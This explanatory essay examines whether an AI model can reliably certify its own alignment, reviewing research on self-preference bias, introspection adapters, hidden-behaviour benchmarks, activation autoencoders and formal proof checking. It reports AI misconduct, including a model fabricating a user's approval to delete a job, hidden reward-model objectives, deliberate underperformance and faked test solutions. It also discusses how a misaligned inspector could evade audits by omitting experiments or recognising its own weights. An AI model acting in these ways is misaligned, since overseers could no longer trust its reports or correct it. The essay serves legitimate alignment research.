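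A self-inspecting assistant would avoid part of the bias because it receives the weights as a file, not as something it has just written. But it must also decide whether its search was thorough enough, and it has just done that search. It would be wise to have the assistant make that judgment in a new conversation.

Developers could easily overlook the bias. When a model rated a different model's patches, the same question formats separated good patches from bad ones with a score of 0.99. A company that tested its inspector only on other models' work would conclude that the inspector was reliable.

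Suppose that a misaligned assistant is more lenient in long conversations, and would pass itself 10 per cent of the time in a new conversation and 50 per cent of the time at the end of a long one. With the starting figures above, the company would be 99 per cent confident that the assistant was aligned after a pass in the new conversation, and 95 per cent confident after a pass in the long one. The chance that it had approved a misaligned assistant would be about five times as high after the long conversation.

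A related question is whether models prefer their own work when they compare it with someone else's. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer the same 100 prompts. Two other models scored the answers for quality, and the researchers paired answers with nearly equal scores. Each model then chose between its own answer and a rival's, once in each order, so that a habit of picking whichever came first would not count as a preference. The measure of bias is

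β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is how often the model picked its own answer in both orders. The baseline, ρ₀, comes from pairs written by two other models, and is how often the judge picked an arbitrarily designated one of the two in both orders. Subtracting it removes general tastes, such as a liking for long answers.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The difference from baseline ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, which picked its own answer 74.1 per cent of the time against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ability did not predict fairness, since of the 13 models good at telling a clearly better answer from a worse one, six favoured their own answers, four favoured others' and three were neutral.

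Some models may underrate their own alignment rather than overrate it, which would make their reports of misalignment less informative. A company would therefore need to measure the direction and size of the bias in its own assistant.

Yang and colleagues also had the four models with the strongest bias in their own favour compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote. This reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. But the study treated answers as equal in quality if two other models rated them equal, and it cannot fully separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for those of similar models. Choosing the better of two essays is also a different task from judging one's own goals.

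Newer models may be less biased, though the evidence is thin. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of bad behaviour, telling it that either Claude or another company's model had written them. It was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient towards Claude. But telling a model who wrote something is the cue that barely affected the models in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, so this test could miss a much larger bias.

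### An honest inspector with the wrong standard

A verdict can also be false when the inspector is truthful, impartial and good at its job. If the graders who trained a second coding assistant rewarded fast code and marked down code that stopped to check its inputs, the assistant might learn to leave out security checks. It might also come to believe that good programmers leave them out.

When this assistant reads its own weights, it correctly identifies the components that suppress security checks and understands what they do. It labels them efficient coding style, reports them as evidence that its training worked, and sincerely answers yes when asked whether it is aligned.

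The assistant in this story isn't lying, so making it more sincere won't change its verdict. Better interpretability tools won't change it either, because the assistant already understands its weights but judges them by the wrong standard. Training shaped both its conduct and its idea of good conduct, so the two agree. An assistant like this passes itself about as often as an aligned one does. This means q is 99 per cent and a pass gives the company no evidence of alignment, just as if the assistant were lying.

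Looking for signs of lying would not help here. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a harmful goal from one that believes its harmful conduct is good.

Training can distort a model's conduct without distorting the standard by which it judges that conduct, though how often it distorts both is an open question. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models made harmful by additional training also described themselves as more harmful, so their idea of harm had evidently survived the change in their behaviour. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia, but weaker and less consistent in those trained on code.

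The company can reduce its exposure by asking for facts instead of a verdict. The second assistant would readily answer "In which situations do you leave out input checks?", and the company can then apply its own standard to the answer. But the company has to think of that question. If it asks for "anything concerning", the answer depends on what the assistant counts as concerning.

### Faults without a motive

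The argument about lying assumes a model with a goal that release would serve and enough foresight to protect that goal. But misalignment may affect only some of a model's behavior. The assistant with the rare trigger need not have any goal. It behaves well while the trigger is absent, so it would report honestly on what it finds in its weights. If it misses the trigger, it does so because it lacks the skill to find it, not because it is lying.

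Developers' observations so far mostly fit this picture. Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, and found it working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. The model did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own, and Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments.

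If only one in ten misaligned assistants lied, and the rest passed themselves 30 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the company's confidence to 96 per cent, nearly as high as if none of them lied. This percentage understates the remaining risk, though, because a model that can plan how to get past an inspection can probably also plan to do more damage afterwards.

A model can also make a false statement just to get past a check, without any long-term plan. In one incident that Anthropic found, Fable 5.1 tried to delete another job to free up computing power for an experiment. The deletion required the user's explicit approval, so the model fabricated a quotation in which the user gave it. An alignment inspection is also a check that a model has to pass to complete a task, and a model could make a false statement to pass it too.

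### A fresh copy as the inspector

The company can also have a new copy of the assistant do the inspecting. This copy wrote none of the suspect code, so it has no earlier work to defend, and its input normally lacks the trigger. If the misbehaviour arises from circumstances, such as hours of frustrating work on a task that cannot be finished honestly, a new copy would not have been through them.

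However, a new copy has the same weights. If the assistant learned a stable goal in training, every copy has that goal and could serve it by protecting the others. Although the company can keep a trigger out of the input, it would have to use a different model to avoid the goal.

The company could try to stop the copy from acting on the goal by not telling it whose weights it is reading. For example, the company could provide twenty unlabelled files, one containing the assistant's own weights and several others containing planted faults. An inspector that passed every file would be caught missing the planted faults. To protect only its own file, it would have to recognise that file, which might not be difficult, because it could load each one and see which model answers as it does.

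The inspector might also notice that it was being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, an investigator with interpretability tools found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 per cent. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Some of the changes may have been harmless. But a request to judge its own alignment is easy to recognise as a test, so it would be rash to assume that the inspecting copy doesn't know what is at stake.

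### Findings that others can repeat

The assistant could publish its raw findings along with its verdict. If it claims that weakening certain neurons stops a behaviour, outsiders with the weights can weaken those neurons and check for themselves, much as visitors to a web page can compare Qwen with and without Astra's edit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 notes that the model made a similar recommendation in interviews about its welfare, repeatedly asking the researchers to verify its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. A misaligned model could make the same request to seem trustworthy, but the advice would still be good.

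Outsiders could check the assistant's findings by repeating only a sample. Suppose the assistant publishes 10,000 findings, 100 of them false, and outsiders repeat 500 chosen at random. They have a better than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one false finding. If only ten are false, the chance falls to about 40 per cent, so an assistant trying to avoid detection would falsify very few.

A misaligned assistant would do better to leave something out than to falsify results. Repeating the published experiments would confirm the reported results, but it wouldn't show which experiments the assistant ran and didn't mention, or avoided running. A verdict that the model is aligned, unlike a confession that includes the trigger string, depends on how well the assistant chose where to look. Outsiders can test that choice only by running their own experiments, which means doing the inspection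 themselves.

Anthropic's September assessment shows how this can matter even when nobody is trying to deceive. Before publishing it, the company gave Mythos 5 a draft and access to many of its internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. Mythos 5 belongs to the same family as the assessed model and might favour it. It reported that the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data, and that its reservations concerned "selection rather than accuracy". The draft described one incident in which the new model read files outside its test environment. Internally, staff had grouped this incident with two others, which the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two and considered them less concerning. Repeating every experiment in the draft would not have revealed that staff had grouped the three incidents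 together.

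## How well models report what training put into them

Researchers can also test a model's self-reports by planting a behaviour in it, because they then know the right answer. Several groups have now tried this on hundreds of models. The models sometimes describe what they have learned, but they also sometimes miss the behaviour, conceal it or make something up.

### Acting on a preference before being able to state it

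A model can learn to do something before it can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, to make choices for 100 invented characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines according to how much he cared about five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers set these preferences at random, so that the model couldn't guess them from common sense, and trained it only on the choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much each attribute mattered to the character and compared its answer with the preferences its choices revealed.

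Early in training, the model's choices already matched the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions matched its choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately. So a model can give a false account of its preferences without any deception, because it is too early in training or too small.

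Atkinson and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that the parts of a model that put knowledge into words can use it only if it is available early enough in the network. The version that reported accurately stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. A 14-billion-weight model that normally reported badly did much better when they restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

They also devised a test for accurate reporters that doesn't use the models' statements. For 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to making choices and to describing them. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. This is attractive for certification because the company wouldn't have to rely on what the model says. But these are group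 averages from one artificial task, and nobody had trained the models to mislead. A model that consulted its real preferences to misstate them might also score well.

### An adapter that makes models describe themselves

Researchers can train models to report accurately on what training put into them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a model describe how further training has changed it, but the method did not extend to unfamiliar kinds of behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (April 2026) tried this approach with larger models and a much more varied set of behaviours.

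1. Take one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, and make nearly 700 copies, each with further training that gives it a known behaviour. One copy mentions tidal pools whatever the subject. Another introduces errors only when a user asks it to fix spelling.
2. Write general questions for each copy, such as whether it has unusual characteristics that appear only with certain prompts, along with true answers in the first person.
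3. Train a single adapter, attaching it to one copy after another, so that each copy gives its own true answer.
4. Attach the adapter to copies that it hasn't been trained on, have another model score the answers for accuracy, and train the adapter further to prefer accurate answers to invented ones.
5. Attach the finished adapter to a model whose behaviour it has never met, made from the same original, and ask it the questions.

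Let M be the original model, Δᵢ the change that gives copy i its behaviour, and A the adapter. The training in step 3 lowers the average, over all copies and questions, of

−log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A),

where x is a question and y is the true answer for that copy. The adapter is the same for every copy but the right answer differs, so the adapter can't succeed everywhere by storing one answer. It has to make use of what Δᵢ has put into the model.

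On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the smallest adapter of this type, confined to one layer, reached 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly draws out an ability the model already has. The ability also grows with model size. With an adapter, the rate of correct reports on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7 per cent in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent in the one with 14 billion.

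This is the best evidence so far that a trained model contains a usable description of its own behaviour. But without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10 per cent at every model size, so larger models did not report their behaviour more often when researchers simply asked.

### Models trained not to confess

The copies in these experiments had no training in concealment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 56 models trained to hide a behaviour. The test covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers implanted the behaviour and how they taught the model to hide it.

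The researchers implanted each behaviour by training the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. The resulting models often confessed when asked. So the researchers used an automated system to extract confessions, had another language model rewrite them to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half the models, the training also penalised the original confessions, which made it harder to get them to confess.

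An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigates each model. It can chat with the model and use whatever extra tool the researchers are testing, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeds if any guess is right.

The agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with an introspection adapter as its tool, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best one that looked at the model's internals. The adapter produced a correct report at least once from 50 of the 56 models, even though Sheshadri and colleagues had worked hard to prevent this. Its lead over other tools may be smaller than six points, though. The revised version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0 per cent for a tool that neither inspects the model's internals nor asks it to describe itself. Instead, a helper model writes the beginnings of many texts and the model being audited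 continues them. The 58.0 and 59 per cent figures may not be strictly comparable.

A more basic limitation for certification is that every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour. The agent knows this and has ten chances to name the behaviour. A certifier has to decide whether there is anything to find, and the benchmark can't measure how well a tool does that because it includes no models without planted behaviours.

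Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models from outside AuditBench. Nine of them refused harmful requests in plain English but complied when the requests were in a cipher. Another model summarised the reports into five guesses, which revealed the willingness to comply in 57.8 per cent of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. But the reports never mentioned the cipher. A coding assistant that behaved this way might admit to inserting vulnerabilities without being able to name the trigger. That would still be very useful to the company, which could at least withhold the assistant.

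Two other models deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, these models reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of their answers. However, AuditBench models that did not underperform deliberately also reported it in 15.8 per cent of theirs, so a single report only about doubles the odds that a model does so.

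### Behaviour that was there from the start

In these experiments, researchers trained the adapter on an ordinary model and added the hidden behaviour to a separate copy. But if a model were inspecting itself, they would have to train the adapter on a model that already had the goals being inspected.

Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench models. One gave uniformly positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but not to other people. The other faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. Neither model reported its behaviour without an adapter, but with one trained on the ordinary original model, they did so in 22 and 26 per cent of answers. The researchers then treated each model as the original, made copies of it with other behaviours, and trained a new adapter on those copies. The rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent.

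The fall makes sense because the correct answer for each copy in training describes the behaviour that researchers have just added, never the one that all the copies share. Training therefore doesn't reward the adapter for reporting the shared behaviour, so it is more surprising that the rates stayed above zero. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the adapter learns a fairly general habit of reporting. That interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on two behaviours and an adapter without the refinement in step 4.

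If the company made copies of its assistant and trained an adapter on them, the trigger would be in every copy. The company could start from an earlier version instead, but would have to know when the assistant acquired the trigger. At a rate of 8 per cent, a hundred questions would yield about eight correct reports, and the company would have to recognise them among the other answers.

The other finding comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Its aim was to exploit the faults of reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. The model read descriptions of 52 supposed faults, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate. Researchers trained it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. Three of four human teams who knew nothing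 about its training discovered the objective.

Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to a reconstruction of this model and asked the model 100 general questions. It reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without the adapter. The model had picked up one of the 16 by generalising rather than through direct training. But it never reported that it was trying to please a reward model.

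The result partly reflects the method, since the adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model and no deeper motives. Still, it shows how little a list of behaviours may reveal about a goal. A reader told that the assistant likes to put chocolate in recipes would probably think it eccentric. Its goal of doing whatever it believes its graders will reward is more worrying, because that goal affects what it will do in situations nobody has listed.

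### Invented reports

Adapters also produce false confessions. Shenoy and colleagues found that models with none of the planted behaviours tended to claim behaviours from the adapter's training. This matters because a confession is strong evidence only if false confessions are rare.

In July, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested how well eight versions of Qwen3-14B could report what they had learned in training. Seven had a hidden behaviour and one, the control, had none. The researchers asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described what the model had learned.

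The introspection adapter's hit rate averaged 0.39 but varied widely between models. It was 1.00 for a model that worked French phrases into its replies when the prompt contained a French cue, and 0.00 for one that replied entirely in French when given a trigger. In the two cases where the adapter failed completely, at least 99 per cent of the answers confidently described some other behaviour, so an auditor who didn't already know the truth could not have distinguished these failures from the perfect result.

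Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each suspect model, using the data from that model's further training. They average the model's activations on that data and on ordinary prompts, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents the learned behaviour. They train the adapter to keep the model's activations close to this direction while the model answers questions about itself. This alone may lead the model to act out the behaviour, for example by answering in French, so they add a term to the training objective that keeps it describing the behaviour in English.

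This raised the average hit rate to 0.66, with all eight models giving some correct reports, and cut the share of invented answers from 0.59 to 0.29. Despite this improvement, the models still invented answers too often to be reliable inspectors.

The new adapter's reports followed what the model had learned and did not just summarise the training data. The researchers saved the French-switching model at five stages of training and built an adapter for each. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model was still bad at responding to its trigger, and jumped above 0.50 once the model had learned to respond. There was also some sign that the reports could go further than the data. A model that had learned to give false answers to trivia questions, and had become untruthful more widely, reported a general tendency to say untrue things. However, the automated judge probably overcounted such general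 reports, since independent raters agreed with it only about 30 per cent of the time.

The method requires the suspect model's training data, which a developer would have but an outsider usually wouldn't. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, a November paper from Google DeepMind, kept the single shared adapter and looked at why it copes badly with unfamiliar models. They found that it quickly memorises the copies on which it trains. Their remedy is to blend the weights of two copies,

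θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, with λ between 0 and 1,

and train the adapter to describe the behaviours of both. Blending creates any number of new models at almost no cost. On the Qwen version of AuditBench it raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15 to roughly 20 per cent. On the quarter of the models that were hardest to crack, it added less than half a point.

### Changes that nobody planted

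Developers are more likely to worry about unintended side effects of training than about behaviours someone planted on purpose. For example, further training on a harmless task can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied such changes in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026). They downloaded 213 models that members of the public had made from Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, mostly for their own purposes. They gave each model and its original 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and scored how far each complied. The difference in scores showed whether the model had become safer or riskier in each category. They then trained adapters to make the models report this difference themselves.

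They tried an ordinary introspection adapter and a new one that processes the original model's activations separately from the changes due to further training. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the models' activations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on models not used to train the adapters, where the choices were "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier".

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
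|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model with no adapter | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Simple classifier | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| New adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

Without help, the models were worse than random guessing at reporting how they had changed. The adapters helped a great deal, but on new categories the ordinary adapter did no better than always giving the most common answer, and on Gemma the new adapter did only slightly better. Always giving the most common answer earns high accuracy when that answer is much more common than the others. On a measure that counts each of the three answers equally, the new adapter scored 43.5 on Qwen's new categories, against 21.7 for always giving the same answer. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that a simple classifier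 remains competitive, and that an adapter's main advantage is that it can explain the change in words.

This experiment is closer to real life than AuditBench, but the researchers could be less sure of the models' true behaviours because they had to find them by testing instead of planting them. They trained the adapters to predict the results of those tests. If a model misbehaved only on a rare string that appeared in none of the 1,523 requests, the correct answer in the training data would be "unchanged".

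### Putting activations into words

An adapter changes how a model answers questions about itself, while Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't require asking the model anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described them in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

The method uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single point in a text and writes a short description of them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. If h is the list of activations, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

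‖h − R(z)‖².

A description scores well only if it contains enough information to rebuild the activations. On the researchers' scale, 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the formula doesn't require readable English, they first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text so that the verbalizer starts out writing sensibly.

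This partly separates the system doing the reporting from the model being examined. The verbalizer begins as a copy of the model, but its training rewards it for conveying what is in the activations, not for giving a good impression. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may therefore report honestly even if the model would lie. That seems plausible to the extent that the training succeeds.

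Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, suggesting that it was treating Russian as the user's first language. This led the auditors to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

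In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which might look like deception. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and deception appeared in them only when the model wrote the number down. A separate method for tracing which parts of a network influence its output confirmed that the earlier calculation had influenced the answer more than the tool's result had.

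The audit also found that the model often recognised tests without mentioning it. In a staged scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Its reasoning showed no suspicion, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers checked 50 points in each response across 16 sets of tests, and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. In ten of the sets, more than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

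Nobody can look up what a model really believes, so the researchers had to check the descriptions indirectly. They tried several ways:

- They changed the descriptions and watched the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. About half the time, it changed its rhyme accordingly.
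- They looked for a private code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the plain meaning of the words.
- They made the tests more realistic, which should make a model less suspicious. Signs of awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 sets of tests that they rewrote.
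- They compared the descriptions with the text that the model was reading. A substantial share of the specific claims were false, and further training did not reduce it. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true.

The first three checks are good evidence that the descriptions are at least partly true of the model, but the last is a reason not to rely on any single sentence. That check also covers only claims about the text, which anyone can look up. The error rate is unknown for claims about the model's beliefs and aims, which are the ones that matter for alignment.

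The autoencoders succeeded where the introspection adapter failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden aim of pleasing reward models. Using the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations, the agent could identify the aim even without the training data. Typically it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. This worked only on activations from just before the middle of the network. At a later layer the descriptions mentioned particular biases but never the aim, so an auditor who had chosen that layer would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

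A dormant trigger may be harder to find than an aim like this one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model might be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. It is also impractical to describe every point in a text of more than about ten thousand tokens, because each description is about 500 tokens long.

### Who trains the tool and who scores it

Introspection adapters get a model to report on itself, and autoencoders read its activations, but neither translates its weights into a statement of its goals. A few tools come closer. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) classifies what an adapter does from its weights alone. *LoRAcles* (2026) describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. These models do better than earlier tools on AuditBench and are the first to have some success at naming triggers that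 consist of a topic or meaning, which is encouraging for finding the assistant's trigger. But these tools are mostly used on the difference between a known original and a modified version, which is much smaller than a whole model, and they have to take the original as their baseline.

The detection rates were also measured on a particular kind of fault. In most of these experiments, researchers gave a model one behaviour through brief extra training on examples or documents. Boëlle and colleagues say that changes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, remain difficult for their method. Many people expect unintended goals to arise in that kind of training. Future models may also edit their own weights, which would leave a method like Kutsyk and Zieliński's no training data to use.

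A rate such as 50 models out of 56 applies to the assistant only if the assistant's faults resemble the planted ones. Planting more varied faults makes that assumption safer. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of categories of behaviour in training from one to seven, the rate of correct reports on new behaviours from the same categories rose from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench, however, the same increase raised the rate only from 1.9 to about 10 per cent, and the last two categories added nothing.

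In all of this work, researchers rather than the suspect model chose the behaviours, supplied or measured the true answers, trained the tool and scored the results. Even when the model produces the reports, the reason to believe them is the researchers' work. A company could use its assistant's reports in the same way, after measuring their reliability on known cases. If the assistant trained its own adapter, it would decide which behaviours to plant and what counted as a true answer, and the company would have to trust it without an independent check.

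## Letting the model write a proof that a simple program checks

The company could ask its assistant for a proof rather than take its word. The assistant would inspect its own weights and try to prove that it has some desirable property. A trusted checker, which is a small and well-understood program, would then test each step of the proof. The company would accept the conclusion if every step is valid and otherwise issue no certificate.

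A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A simple program can check each statement, and it makes no difference who wrote the proof. If the axioms are true and the checker works properly, no false statement has a valid proof. So if the property being proved is one that misaligned assistants lack, a misaligned assistant cannot prove that it has it, and q, the chance that a misaligned assistant passes itself, is zero in the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem.

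A misaligned assistant could leave a harmful component out of an ordinary report, but this wouldn't work in a proof that covers every input. The proof has to account for the component, or it has a gap and the checker rejects it. The assistant could pretend that it had found no proof, but then it wouldn't get the certificate.

### Proof-carrying code and program checking

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes this approach for ordinary software, where a computer has to run a stranger's program without letting it do damage. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as "never read memory outside this range", and the stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer derives a formula from the program that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy, then checks that the proof establishes this formula. If someone alters the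 program in transit, the formula normally changes too, and the proof fails the check. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had proposed checking a program's answers instead, one at a time, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). In one of their examples, a program reports that two diagrams made of points and lines differ, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the diagrams at random, shuffles the names of its points, and runs the program to test whether the result matches the first diagram. If the diagrams differ, a correct program reports a match exactly when the checker picked the first. If they are the same, the shuffled diagram gives no clue to which one the checker picked, so in each round the program has an even chance of giving an answer that contradicts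 its original report. A false report has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds.

### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, extended this kind of checking to trained models. A self-proving model answers a question and then tries to convince a verifier, which is a program that people have written by hand for that kind of question. The verifier V is sound if, for every question x and every wrong answer y,

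Pr[V accepts y as the answer to x] ≤ s,

where s is a small probability of error. This has to hold whatever the model does, even if it has unlimited computing power and a copy of V's code.

The guarantee about the model is weaker because it holds only on average. If V accepts a share β of the model's answers to questions drawn at random from some distribution, at least a share β − s of the model's answers are correct.

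Amit and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 6.3 million weights, which had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and supply the numbers −1 and 3 as its proof. The verifier can then check that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger. If the model had answered 3, no pair of whole numbers would have worked. Here s is zero.

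Training on examples of accepted proofs produced a model that could prove its answers to 60.3 per cent of questions. Including the intermediate steps of the calculation in the examples raised this to 96.0 per cent. That model answered 98.6 per cent of questions correctly, so it sometimes had the right answer without a valid proof. A user who discards every unproved answer avoids all the wrong answers but also loses a few correct ones.

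Each proof establishes only that a particular answer is correct, and nothing about the weights or the model's future answers. But without certifying its assistant, the company could still accept code only if it comes with a proof that it obeys a security policy. If somebody typed the trigger, the assistant would write vulnerable code and the checker would reject it. This is probably the most useful thing proofs can do for the company at present, though it protects only against faults the policy covers. For example, a policy that stops code from reading outside its own memory would not stop it from emailing the customer list to a stranger. Nobody knows how to write a checker for much of what people ask of a language model, such as advice or a summary.

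### A certificate for two ReLU units

A proof about the weights has to cover a whole range of inputs at once. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3/4) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3/4).

The claim is that z₁ + z₂ is never more than 1/2. The proof starts from four facts.

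1. x₁ ≤ 1
2. x₂ ≤ 1
3. z₁ − x₁/4 ≤ 0
4. z₂ − x₂/4 ≤ 0

Facts 1 and 2 come from the range of the inputs. Facts 3 and 4 hold because the graph of a ReLU unit only bends upwards, so it never rises above the straight line between its endpoints. Here z₁ is 0 when x₁ is 0 and 1/4 when x₁ is 1, so the line is x₁/4.

The certificate is four numbers: 1/4, 1/4, 1 and 1. The checker confirms that none of them is negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse an inequality. Then it multiplies each fact by its number and adds up the results. The x terms on the left cancel, leaving z₁ + z₂, and the right side adds up to 1/4 + 1/4 + 0 + 0 = 1/2, which proves the claim for infinitely many inputs.

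Finding the four numbers may take a large optimisation program that uses approximate arithmetic and has bugs. Gokavarapu points out that nobody needs to trust that program, because the checker works in exact fractions. If the assistant claimed that z₁ + z₂ never exceeds 0.4, it could not find four numbers that passed, because the claim is false when both inputs are 1.

However, straight lines often give bounds that are too loose. Suppose two units receive the same number x, between −1 and 1, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The output is always zero, but bounding each unit separately by straight lines proves only that it is at most 1/2. Treating x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 as separate cases fixes this, because within each case both units follow a straight line exactly. The certificate for a larger network is a tree of such cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each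 branch, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the size of such a proof could grow exponentially with the number of units.

### How large a network anyone can verify

Verification tools have competed every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems in the 2026 competition, which ranked 13 tools. The table lists some of the problems the tools had to attempt, whether or not they solved them.

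| Network | Weights | Property to prove | Time allowed per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same verdict throughout a region that contains a sentence's paraphrases | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turning advice obeys set rules | About 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
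| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label if some or all of 150,528 pixel values change | 20 minutes on average |

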